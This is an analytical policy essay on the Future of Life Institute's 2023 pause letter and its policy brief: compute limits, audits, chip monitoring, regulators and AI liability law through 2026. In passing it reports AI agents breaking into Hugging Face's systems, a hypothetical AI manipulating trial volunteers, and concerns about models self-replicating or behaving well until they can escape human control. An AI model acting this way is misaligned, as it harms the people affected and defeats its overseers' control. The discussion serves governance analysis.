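# How the Future of Life Institute Developed and Defended the Policy Demands of Its 2023 Pause Letter

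## The pause letter's demands and the brief that expanded them

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit organisation that has worked since 2014 on the dangers of AI, biotechnology and nuclear technology. Its *About us* page gives its mission as steering such technologies "away from extreme, large-scale risks and towards benefiting life". In 2023 its president was Max Tegmark, a professor of physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and its executive director was Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz. FLI's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. The letter also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly.

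The letter also contained a short list of policies. Three weeks later, the Future of Life Institute expanded that list into a fourteen-page brief for governments, *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023).

FLI staff wrote the letter after consulting AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused non-profits. The other signatories saw it only when FLI asked them to sign, according to FLI's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (31 March 2023). By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including Elon Musk's. Musk had funded FLI's first AI safety research grants, but the institute now refuses money from any AI company, including his, according to its *Finances* page.

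The signatories asked for the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors". During it, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit and oversee. The protocols were to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". That is the standard of proof in a criminal trial, and a very demanding one for software that its own makers do not fully understand. The supporting footnote cites a much weaker international principle, that AI systems should pose no "unreasonable safety risk". The signatories justified the timing by answering "That point is now" to OpenAI's statement that independent review before training might become important "at some point".

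### Compute, training runs and the line at GPT-4

A model such as GPT-4 starts out as an enormous set of numbers, called parameters, with more or less random values. In training, computers feed it text, compare its predictions with what comes next, and adjust the parameters to make its predictions slightly better. A training run is this whole process. Compute is the computing power a run uses, measured in arithmetic operations.

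Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 specialised Nvidia chips for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that the training took 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That works out to an average of about 100 trillion operations a second for each chip.

Critics noticed that the letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". The Future of Life Institute answered in the FAQ that most researchers "currently" regarded the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for a system's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. It also narrowed the demand, allowing laboratories to continue other AI research and products already on the market to remain there. It said that only "a very small pool of actors" had the means to exceed the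 threshold. The brief supported this with a chart showing an estimate that GPT-4 had taken about eight times as much compute as the next largest model.

This definition was reasonable for March 2023, but it was hard to apply. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute, so FLI was asking every other laboratory to stay under a limit that only OpenAI knew. Outsiders would also have struggled to check compliance. When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its test scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI also estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, or by a factor of about 2.2 every six months. An outsider relying on test scores could therefore have missed a violation as large as all the growth the six-month pause was meant to prevent. Verifying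 the pause would have required records from data centres, which no government was collecting in 2023.

Training compute has also become a weaker proxy for capability over time. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 on less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 was better at coding and search, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). The saving came from new methods of post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model that has already learned from a large body of text. These methods cut the compute needed in the earlier stage roughly tenfold for the same performance. Meanwhile, training runs on GPT-4's scale became ordinary. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 of them a month. By then, a threshold fixed at GPT-4's compute would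 have covered many unremarkable models and might have missed some strong ones.

### Seven demands, seven recommendations

Both documents list seven policies, which makes them look more alike than they are.

| Letter, March 2023 | Brief, April 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| New and capable regulatory authorities for AI | 3. National AI agencies | The brief spells out the powers an agency should have |
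| Oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of compute | 2. Regulation of access to compute | Tracking becomes permission: developers must complete a risk assessment first |
| Provenance and watermarking, to tell real from synthetic content and to track model leaks | 5. Measures against model leaks; 7. Standards for AI-generated content and recommendations | One demand becomes two, and the second gains duties of loyalty to users |
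| Auditing and certification | 1. Third-party auditing and certification | Moves to first place and becomes mandatory before deployment |
| Liability for AI-caused harm | 4. Liability for AI-caused harm | Becomes strict liability for some developers |
| Public funding for technical safety research | 6. The same | The brief names research fields and a minimum share of some public resources |
| Institutions to cope with economic and political disruption | None | Dropped |

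The split in the third row separates two largely unrelated techniques that the letter had confusingly grouped as "watermarking". A mark in a picture or recording helps people tell that AI made it, while a mark in a model's parameters or behaviour helps its developer prove where a stolen copy came from. FLI wanted governments to make model watermarks compulsory, but for content labelling it wanted research money and standards first, presumably because the techniques were less ready.

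By April, FLI also wanted the law to impose duties of loyalty. These concern AI systems that quietly serve their developer's interests at the user's expense, for example by steering a traveller towards a particular airline. Nothing in the March letter's policy list corresponds to these duties, but loyalty does appear elsewhere in the letter as a research goal. The signatories wanted research to make existing systems "accurate, safe, interpretable, transparent, robust, aligned, trustworthy, and loyal".

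The brief omits the letter's last demand, which was for "well-resourced institutions" to deal with the "dramatic economic and political disruptions (especially to democracy)" that AI would cause. Its introduction repeats the worry that advanced systems could destabilise labour markets and political institutions and concentrate power in a few unelected corporations, but none of its seven recommendations follows from this. FLI gave no reason, beyond saying that its list was "by no means exhaustive". One likely explanation is that the seven recommendations could all draw on existing rules or proposals, such as the European Union's draft AI Act, American export controls or a published academic proposal. There was no comparable draft for dealing with mass unemployment or damage to elections. A government that followed the brief in full would have had rules for AI developers but no plan for the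 people whose jobs AI took, even though the signatories had asked whether we should "automate away all the jobs".

### From laboratories to governments

The letter is addressed mainly to companies. It calls on laboratories to pause and to write the protocols. Even its policy list opens with an instruction to developers, who "must work with policymakers" to speed up the development of governance. The only task it gives to governments alone is the fallback moratorium.

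In the brief, FLI turned to governments directly. The subtitle concerns what policymakers can do now, and the introduction offers them recommendations "regardless of whether the labs will heed our call". This was prudent, because a voluntary pause needs every leading laboratory to agree, while a liability law or an audit requirement does not. The policy demands could therefore remain useful even if the laboratories did not pause. On 30 May, the Future of Life Institute (2023) reported "no hint of a pause".

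The brief is less consistent about how much the pause matters. If governments should act whatever the laboratories do, the recommendations do not depend on a pause. Yet in the conclusion FLI called a pause "necessary to mobilize the instruments of public policy", and both claims cannot be strictly true. The charitable reading is that a pause would make the policies easier to enact and more likely to arrive in time, and FLI's argument supports that weaker claim.

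### Why join a pause to policy

That argument begins with competition, which FLI wrote gives companies an incentive to develop aggressively "at the expense of caution". It pointed to news that technology firms were cutting their ethics teams. In the FAQ, it also supposed that the laboratories would like to pause but were afraid to do it alone. A laboratory that stops by itself loses ground to its rivals and does little to slow the field, but none loses ground if they all stop together.

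Later events bear this premise out fairly well. Epoch AI attributes OpenAI's choices over GPT-5 largely to market pressure, because rivals were ahead in coding and a longer training effort would have taken too much time. According to CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*, workers at leading AI companies called for a slowdown in July 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was among the industry leaders who said they supported pacing the technology's advance. In September, Altman discussed with his staff a voluntary pause coordinated with rival laboratories, though Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that agreement with competitors might be difficult. An executive who will consider stopping if the others stop too is what one would expect if FLI's premise is right, though an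 executive with no intention of stopping might say the same thing.

FLI's next premise, which few people would dispute, is that governance is "slow and deliberate" while AI development is neither. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and it was still a draft when FLI cited it two years later. The United States had only a voluntary framework for assessing AI risks.

From these two premises, FLI concluded that governments needed a temporary pause in frontier AI development to "hold the moving target still" while they laid the foundations. In the same sentence, however, FLI conceded that its recommendations "may not be fully achievable within a six month window", and in the FAQ it wrote that the governance steps would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". Development would therefore have resumed before the rules were finished. The pause also covered only large training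 runs, so laboratories could have kept buying chips and improving their algorithms, then resumed training from a stronger position.

FLI responded to this in two ways. First, it claimed less for the pause. In the FAQ, it presented the pause as valuable partly because it would help "channel the political will" for reform, which six months might achieve even if no law passed in that time. Second, it made the pause longer. The letter had asked for at least six months, but in the brief FLI described its call as one for a pause "until" laboratories had protocols that ensured safety, which could take years. FLI could not then rely on its reassurance elsewhere in the FAQ that six months was too short for other countries to catch up.

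Jonas Schuett, a research fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, thought the proposed pause should have been conditional from the start. In a November interview with Marketplace, *You realized the AI you’re creating may be dangerous. Now what?* (2023), he described a scheme from a paper he had co-written. Developers would test their models for specific dangerous capabilities. For example, they might test whether a model could copy itself and acquire resources by giving it smaller tasks, such as opening a bitcoin wallet or solving a CAPTCHA. A developer whose model failed would stop work on it and withhold it until the developer could show that it was safe enough. Other leading developers, who might be close to building the same thing, would stop too. There might be many such pauses, or none. Schuett called FLI's version "not particularly realistic" and doubted it was even desirable.

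He was a little unfair to call the proposal a single six-month moratorium, since the letter said "at least" six months. His objection still holds, because a pause defined by its length stops safe and dangerous projects alike and can end while the danger remains. The precedent FLI cites in its FAQ, the 1975 Asilomar conference, supports the objection. Biologists had halted experiments with recombinant DNA before the conference, which then banned certain experiments and set rules for the others. Those rules allowed research to go ahead.

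Schuett acknowledged weaknesses in his alternative. Good tests did not exist for every dangerous capability, and perhaps a few dozen people in the world could run the ones that did. An agreement among rival companies to stop work together was also "probably just illegal" under competition law. That legal problem applies equally to the voluntary pause in FLI's letter, although a government moratorium would avoid it. To get around competition law, Schuett proposed that developers hire the same outside auditor and write the duty to pause into their contracts, with government enforcement at some later point.

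In September 2026 OpenAI halted the roll-out of a new model over safety concerns, and specialists commented on the decision in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. The halt was closer to Schuett's trigger than to a fixed date. But only one company held back one release, with no mechanism to stop anybody else. The brief's first recommendation concerns the auditor who might have supplied such a mechanism.

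## Audits, limits on computing power and a national regulator

The Future of Life Institute's first three recommendations would require a new model to pass a risk assessment before training and receive an auditor's certificate before release, and would have a national agency supervise AI.

### A certificate before release

A model would need a certificate if it met any one of three conditions: it was general-purpose, its training took a large amount of compute, or its intended use was likely to affect people's rights or wellbeing. The last condition covers even small programs, such as FLI's example of a credit-scoring system that discriminates against certain ethnic groups. FLI included general-purpose systems because they can develop abilities that their makers did not expect, so nobody can list the risks in advance. The pause applied only to systems more powerful than GPT-4, but the certificate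 requirement would cover even a hobbyist's weak chatbot, because it is general-purpose and FLI set no minimum size.

Auditors would run each system through benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) to measure risks such as weaponisation and unethical behaviour. One benchmark that FLI cited, MACHIAVELLI, uses text-based games to measure how far a model seeks power, harms others or breaks ethical rules. The developer would then have to show that it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the risks, disclose any remaining risks "deemed tolerable", and have protocols in place to limit the harm from them.

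This puts the burden of proof on the developer. It is still a lower standard than the pause letter's "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", since a system with known dangers could pass. FLI did not say who would decide which dangers were tolerable.

FLI modelled this scheme on the European Union's draft AI Act. The draft required a "high-risk" system to undergo a conformity assessment, a check against technical standards, before deployment and again after any substantial modification. In some cases an independent body had to do the checking. FLI complained that organisations using the voluntary American framework, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), could "accept" the risks they created for society. It wanted every country to adopt something like the European method, with outside auditors in all cases. But the draft classed systems as high-risk mainly by their intended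 use. That suits a credit-scoring program better than a model with no fixed use, the kind FLI worried about most.

### Permission to use large amounts of compute

FLI chose compute as the earlier point of control because governments can measure it fairly easily and the supply chain for advanced chips is highly centralised. Talent, data and algorithms are harder to monitor. The brief's chart, based on an estimate by Ben Cottier of Epoch AI, showed GPT-4's training compute as about 8 times that of Google's Minerva (700% more) and 71 times that of GPT-3 (7,000% more).

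However, FLI did not propose a numerical limit. It wrote only that governments should make access to "large amounts" of specialised computing power conditional on a comprehensive risk assessment. The assessment would contain a plan for minimising risks, including those that arise when other companies build on the model.

To enforce the condition, governments would monitor the use of compute in data centres. Large suppliers of chips and cloud computing would also have to run know-your-customer checks, as banks do, to establish who was buying and why. The United States had required export licences for many advanced chips since 2022, but only for certain destinations, so American officials could not see chips accumulating inside their own country. Chinese companies had also got around the controls by renting compute from cloud providers.

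FLI also wanted chip firmware, the basic software built into a chip, to alert regulators to unauthorised large training runs. For this it cited a proposal by Yonadav Shavit of Harvard University. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, described a system with three parts:

1. Firmware on each AI chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model parameters in the chip's memory.
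2. The developer keeps a record of every training run, detailed enough to prove how it produced those parameters. Inspectors later take snapshots from a sample of chips and check that each one matches a declared run.
3. Governments track chip sales so that nobody can build up a large secret stock.

Inspectors would need to examine only a random sample of chips. Suppose a developer uses 1% of its chips for an undeclared run, and each of those chips holds a snapshot of it. An inspector who examines 300 chips at random has about a 5% chance (0.99<sup>300</sup>) of missing the run.

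However, Shavit's firmware stores evidence for an inspector to collect, whereas FLI described firmware that raises an alarm. Regular inspections could still catch a training run that lasts for months, but FLI's brief makes detection sound more immediate than it would be under Shavit's proposal, on which the brief relies. Shavit also acknowledged that the system would miss older chips and small training runs.

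### The agency's powers

The agency's powers come from *Why we need a new agency to regulate advanced artificial intelligence* (2021), written by the economist Anton Korinek and published by Brookings. Korinek was responding to the Facebook Files, internal documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen had leaked. He distinguished direct control, which means getting an AI system to do what its operator wants, from social control, which means getting it to act in line with society's interests. Facebook's recommendation system was very good at its assigned task of keeping users engaged, and according to Korinek it spread outrage as a result. An audit that checked only whether the system worked as intended would not have caught this problem.

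Korinek's proposed AI Control Council would decide which systems to oversee, using criteria such as computing power or the number of people a system reaches. It could order assessments of a system's effects on different groups, carry out its own audits and experiments, and impose and enforce remedies for any dangers it found. It would also publish what it learned so that consumers and other developers knew what to look out for.

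FLI adopted these powers and added a duty to keep records of AI safety incidents, such as a wrongful arrest caused by facial recognition. It did not adopt Korinek's rule for dividing work with existing regulators. Under that rule, the council would only advise where another agency already had authority, as with self-driving car accidents, and would step in itself when an effect was new or cut across several agencies' fields. Without such a rule, a medical chatbot could end up with two regulators or none. Korinek also warned that AI experts were scarce and that the council would have to attract them. Under FLI's proposals, the regulator would have to compete for them with private auditors.

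### One model, from chips to release

FLI made access to compute for training general-purpose models above the agency's threshold conditional on "completion" of a risk assessment, but didn't say who would read the assessment or whether anybody could reject it. If completion is enough, a company that wants to train a model above the threshold, for example with ten times GPT-4's compute (about 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations), gets its chips even when its own assessment predicts a disaster. If an official must approve the assessment, the recommendation amounts to a licence to train, and FLI gave no grounds for refusing one.

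Next, the chip seller or cloud provider checks who the company is and what it plans to do. FLI did not specify when a supplier should refuse a customer or whom the supplier should tell. Training then begins in a monitored data centre, and the firmware reports nothing because the run is authorised. If the company discovered halfway through that the model was far better at designing pathogens than the assessment predicted, none of the recommendations would oblige it to stop.

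A company can start using a model internally when training ends. FLI called for a certificate only before deployment and did not define "deployment", so a company could spend months using an uncertified model to write software or help develop the next one.

The company would need an accredited auditor's approval before selling access to the model. FLI did not specify who would accredit auditors, who would choose and pay them, or which test results would count as failure. An auditor chosen and paid by the company has a reason to be lenient. The agency could also order its own impact assessment, but FLI did not say whose judgment would prevail if the auditor approved the model and the agency found it dangerous. The agency would record incidents after release. If the company then substantially modified the model, the European draft would have required a new assessment, but FLI did not say whether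 the certificate it proposed would lapse.

### Three objections

An audit before deployment may come too late, because a sufficiently dangerous system might cause harm or be stolen before anybody tests it. Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, put this objection to Max Tegmark, who had called for "an FDA for AI", after the American agency that approves medicines. Tegmark answered that biologists face the same problem and use biosafety laboratories. Governments heavily regulate research on a lethal virus, not just the sale of the resulting products. When Albergotti replied that a laboratory leak had killed many people anyway, Tegmark said this showed the need for even stronger rules.

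The biosafety analogy is a good argument for controlling research, but it gives little support for audits. The brief's nearest equivalent to research controls is the compute gate, which applies before the dangerous system exists. But the gate still requires the developer to predict what a model will be able to do, and FLI justified its audits partly on the grounds that large models have unexpected abilities. The brief also lacks containment, the most important feature of a biosafety laboratory. FLI asked for no security standard for a model between the end of training and its release.

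A second objection is that compute limits weaken as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power. FLI conceded in the brief that better chips and algorithms would reduce the resources needed, but expected training the most powerful systems to remain too expensive for all but the richest developers. That may be true, but a model does not become safer when somebody else builds a stronger one. Tegmark went further than the brief, telling Albergotti that developers were using extra hardware to make up for "incredibly lousy software", and that the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, proved that far more efficient systems were possible. He compared smaller, more efficient models to nuclear bombs that fit in a suitcase.

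The best reply is that compute limits can still give regulators time, because the first model with a new ability usually comes from a very large training run and cheaper copies follow later. The agency could also lower its threshold as methods improved, though each reduction would cover more companies and universities and make monitoring harder. A threshold based on tested abilities would not become outdated in this way, but a regulator can test a model only once it exists, which brings back the problem Albergotti raised.

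Licensing may also protect the companies that already dominate the market, because a start-up is less able than Google to afford writing assessments and paying auditors. Reed (2026), in *Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, ‘picks winners’*, reported a similar complaint about a new Illinois law on frontier AI (the most advanced models). Korinek argued that well-designed regulation can help innovation by making the rules predictable and preventing a race to the bottom. His argument addresses the concern that regulation slows progress better than the concern that it protects incumbents.

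The objection is weaker against the compute gate, because anybody who can afford a training run far larger than GPT-4's is already rich. It is stronger against FLI's audits, which would cover a start-up selling credit scores. Illinois reserved its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This spares start-ups, but it also exempts a small company with a dangerous model from the audit.

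### The law in late 2026

Governments have adopted much more of the disclosure that FLI wanted than of the control.

| Measure | Status | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Applied since August 2025 | No compulsory independent audit; developers assess and disclose risks |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Independent assessment in some cases |
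| California frontier-AI law | In effect since January 2026 | Disclosure only |
| New York frontier-AI law | Takes effect in January 2027 | Disclosure only |
| Illinois frontier-AI law | Takes effect in January 2027 | Annual independent audit from January 2028 |
| US executive order 14409 | Signed in June 2026 | Voluntary government access |
| US FRONTIER Act | Bill in House committee | Independent assessment of the largest developers |

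The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The American states set their threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>, so GPT-4 would exceed only the European threshold. The conformity assessments that inspired FLI's first recommendation are still not compulsory for high-risk systems. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them in July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

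In California and New York, large developers must publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments and report serious incidents. Illinois copied most of these rules and added an audit requirement. This is the first such requirement in American law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by another law firm, Cooley, describes it as part of a shift from transparency to verification.

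The Illinois audit is much weaker than FLI's certificate. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether a developer has met its legal duties, chiefly to publish a safety framework and follow it. The developer writes that framework, so it could pass by keeping unambitious promises. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But the developer can restrict note-taking and copying, and it can release a model without waiting for an audit. The maximum penalty for a repeat violation is $3 million, at most 0.6% of a covered company's annual revenue.

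Illinois goes further than FLI did on internal use of models. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, by default every three months. The state's incident records are narrower than those FLI proposed, because the definition of a critical safety incident centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks and would not cover a wrongful arrest. Developers must report these incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

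In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), required developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and to share their safety test results. It also covered large computing clusters, but it did not require permission or an independent audit. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*.

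Trump partly changed course after models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos proved able to find and exploit serious software flaws on their own. His June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before other trusted partners receive them. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify by testing their hacking abilities, not by measuring compute. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

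Congress is considering a bill closer to FLI's design. The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Licensed independent organisations would assess whether the largest developers had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. This sets a standard for passing, which FLI had left out, though a sufficiently useful model could meet it while remaining quite dangerous. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 notes that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development or deployment in an emergency, and that the bill would override some state laws on auditing. It might therefore displace the Illinois audit. The bill went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In September, Stan reported in *Senate AI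 bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) that Senate negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block such models.

None of these measures makes access to compute conditional on a risk assessment. The main American proposal on chips, the Chip Security Act, is meant to stop smuggling to China, and negotiators are considering it for the annual defence bill. It would require a way to verify where advanced chips are, such as inspections or location signals from the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster says that Nvidia, one of its members, privately told him it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

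Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal background, pointed out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the March version allows "periodic" inspections, which would give smugglers time to move chips before inspectors arrived. Shavit's random sampling of chips would not solve that problem unless the visits were also unannounced. Location tracking would show where a chip is but not what it is computing. The March text also applies only to chips abroad, so American officials would still be unable to see chips accumulating inside the United States, the gap FLI had noted in the 2022 export controls.

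## Liability, model leaks, safety research funding and labels for AI content

The Future of Life Institute's fourth recommendation deals with harm that happens despite audits and limits on compute, which would apply before anybody used a dangerous model.

People who sue over an injury usually have to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. FLI thought negligence would be hard to prove with AI. Developers do not fully understand their own systems, which can keep learning after sale and be used in ways nobody foresaw. A victim may not know whether to blame the developer, the user, or the deployer (the business that put the model into use).

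FLI asked for two liability rules. The first would make developers of general-purpose systems, and of systems for critical functions, strictly liable for harm their systems caused, even if they had been careful. FLI defined critical functions broadly, as those that could materially affect people's wellbeing or rights. The second rule, joint and several liability, would let a victim recover the whole loss from either the developer or the deployer, if the developer had "explicitly or implicitly" authorised the deployment.

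FLI's reasoning does not quite fit the first rule, strict liability, which holds developers liable even when they have been diligent. FLI wanted liability to impose a cost for "failing to exercise necessary diligence", which describes negligence.

### Who pays for a $10 million loss

Suppose a start-up uses a developer's general-purpose model to control the refrigeration in a warehouse, with the developer's permission. The model switches off the cooling and ruins $10 million of medicines belonging to a wholesaler. The start-up's staff had ignored an alarm, while the developer had run all the usual tests. The start-up has only $1 million and goes bankrupt.

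Under negligence, the start-up owes the full $10 million but can pay only $1 million, and the careful developer owes nothing. If the start-up had been careful too, the wholesaler would have borne the entire loss.

Under strict liability the developer must also pay, but the amount depends on how the court divides the loss. If each company owes only its own share, and the court assigns 60% to the developer and 40% to the start-up, the developer pays $6 million and the start-up pays $1 million of the $4 million it owes. Under joint and several liability, the wholesaler can collect all $10 million from the developer. The developer can then try to reclaim the start-up's share, but will get back at most $1 million.

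| Rule | Developer pays | Start-up pays | Wholesaler loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, nobody careless | $0 | $0 | $10m |
| Negligence, start-up careless | $0 | $1m | $9m |
| Strict liability, separate shares | $6m | $1m | $3m |
| Strict liability, joint and several | $9m | $1m | $0 |

Joint and several liability thus moves the risk of the start-up's bankruptcy from the victim to the developer, which gives the developer a reason to vet its customers or require them to buy insurance. But FLI did not explain what counts as implicit authorisation. A developer that sells access to anybody with a credit card has arguably authorised almost any use. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) takes a narrower view of a similar question, stating that a manufacturer does not consent to another company's add-on merely by making the connection technically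 possible or failing to forbid it.

### Lawsuits and catastrophes

Albergotti asked Max Tegmark whether it would already be too late by the time somebody filed a lawsuit. Tegmark agreed that it would be for "human-extinction level things", but he expected "a lot of lesser disasters" first. He said liability for those would help "instill a culture of safety" and slow companies down, leaving more time to prepare for the larger dangers.

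Liability can fail to deter even disasters far smaller than extinction. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that a court cannot take more from a company than the company has. A developer worth $10 billion loses the same amount whether it causes $10 billion of damage or $1 trillion, so liability gives it no more reason to prevent the larger disaster than the smaller one. The paper concludes that liability should supplement regulation but cannot replace it.

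In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed punitive damages for near misses as a partial solution. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. The developer would pay for their injuries and for the risk that a similar system might have caused a catastrophe. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, these payments could cover a disaster 1,000 times larger than the most insurance could pay, but only ten times larger if there are ten.

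Both Tegmark's reply and Weil's proposal therefore rely on dangerous systems failing in small ways first. Weil acknowledged that a system might behave well until it had a chance to break free of human control. He thought governments might need to approve models in advance, as they do medicines, if near misses turned out to be rare. FLI's brief already included a form of advance approval, but not punitive damages.

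Tegmark's prediction of lesser disasters looks right so far. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible, according to Porcaro's *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026). The stolen data were fairly harmless. OpenAI's Sam Altman afterwards floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026). This shows that a small disaster can create support for liability, though not yet that liability makes companies careful.

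### Is strict liability fair to developers?

Weil's main argument for strict liability is that courts consider too narrow a question in negligence cases. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, a court would ask whether an AI developer ran the standard tests, but probably not whether it should have released the model at all. Since nobody knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe, a developer could follow every best practice and still release something very dangerous.

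A negligence standard can also discourage developers from investigating risks. As van der Merwe and colleagues noted, an investigation creates documents that a victim's lawyers could later use against the developer. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm whether or not it knew about the risk, so it doesn't have this reason to avoid investigating.

Their main worry about strict liability is that a developer pays for all the harm its model does but receives only part of the benefit. A cheap model that speeds up medical research, for example, helps patients who never pay the developer. The developer might therefore hold back a model that would do more good than harm. Weil answered that if the benefits exceeded the risks, developers and their customers would be willing to pay for both. That is convincing when the customers get most of the benefit, but much less so when it goes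 to patients who pay the developer nothing.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises a different objection, that judges and juries with no expertise in AI would end up writing the first safety standards. This objection is stronger against negligence, where a court has to decide what reasonable care would have been, than against strict liability, which mostly avoids that question.

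Small developers have a stronger complaint, because FLI again set no minimum size. Its rule would cover a university group as well as Google, and a $9 million bill like the one in the example would ruin the university group. Developers of open-weight models, who publish the parameters for anybody to download, are especially exposed because they cannot withdraw a model after release or see who is using it. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warned that strict liability could curtail open-source AI. Free-software campaigners at the FSFE (2023) had already complained that European proposals on software would harm smaller and non-profit projects.

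But the same lack of control is a reason to hold these developers liable. Exempting open weights would favour the kind of release that leaves a developer least able to prevent harm. The Legal Priorities Project, a research group, recommended strict liability for malicious use of open-weight models, according to the forum post *Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should reconsider its embrace of strict liability*.

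The European directive offers a sensible compromise. It exempts free and open-source software that people supply outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects. This protects hobbyists and usually leaves the victim with somebody to sue. It does not help when a criminal downloads a free model and uses it directly.

### Liability law in late 2026

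The European Union considered two liability laws and adopted one. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have made it easier for victims to prove fault. FLI had urged the Commission to adopt strict liability for high-risk and general-purpose systems, according to the same forum post, but the proposal did not include it. In February 2025 the Commission said it expected to drop the proposal because there was "no foreseeable agreement" among member states, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). It approved the withdrawal in July and published it in October as *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025) in the Official Journal of the European Union.

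The revised product liability directive survived. It covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Some national governments are late. Januschewsky (2026) noted in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline.

The directive treats AI systems as products and their providers as manufacturers. A victim must prove that the product was defective, meaning that it lacked "the safety that a person is entitled to expect", but does not have to prove carelessness. Courts must presume a defect if the developer withholds relevant evidence, or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely. Companies that are liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable.

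This is much closer to FLI's recommendation than negligence is, but it still has large gaps:

- Only people can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. The wholesaler in the example would get nothing, because it is a company. Nor would a person who suffered only discrimination, such as a victim of the biased credit-scoring system that FLI described in its case for audits.
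- A developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This could matter a great deal for AI, although the directive's preamble states that a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. Some countries may remove the defence.
- A developer is not liable for a product that it never placed on the market or put into service. A model that escapes during testing could therefore fall outside the directive.

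The incidents of 2026 made the last gap a political issue. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk, FLI's head of European policy, said that people and businesses in Europe were not fully protected when big AI companies ran harmful experiments. In October, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new AI liability law, and one Green member wanted it to cover development and testing. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook.

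Each US state has its own liability law. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues found little or no case law on developers of general-purpose models. Most courts did not treat software as a product, and they were reluctant to add to the short list of "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as storing explosives, that carry strict liability. After the Hugging Face break-in, Porcaro argued that advanced AI belongs on that list.

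### Tracing a leaked model

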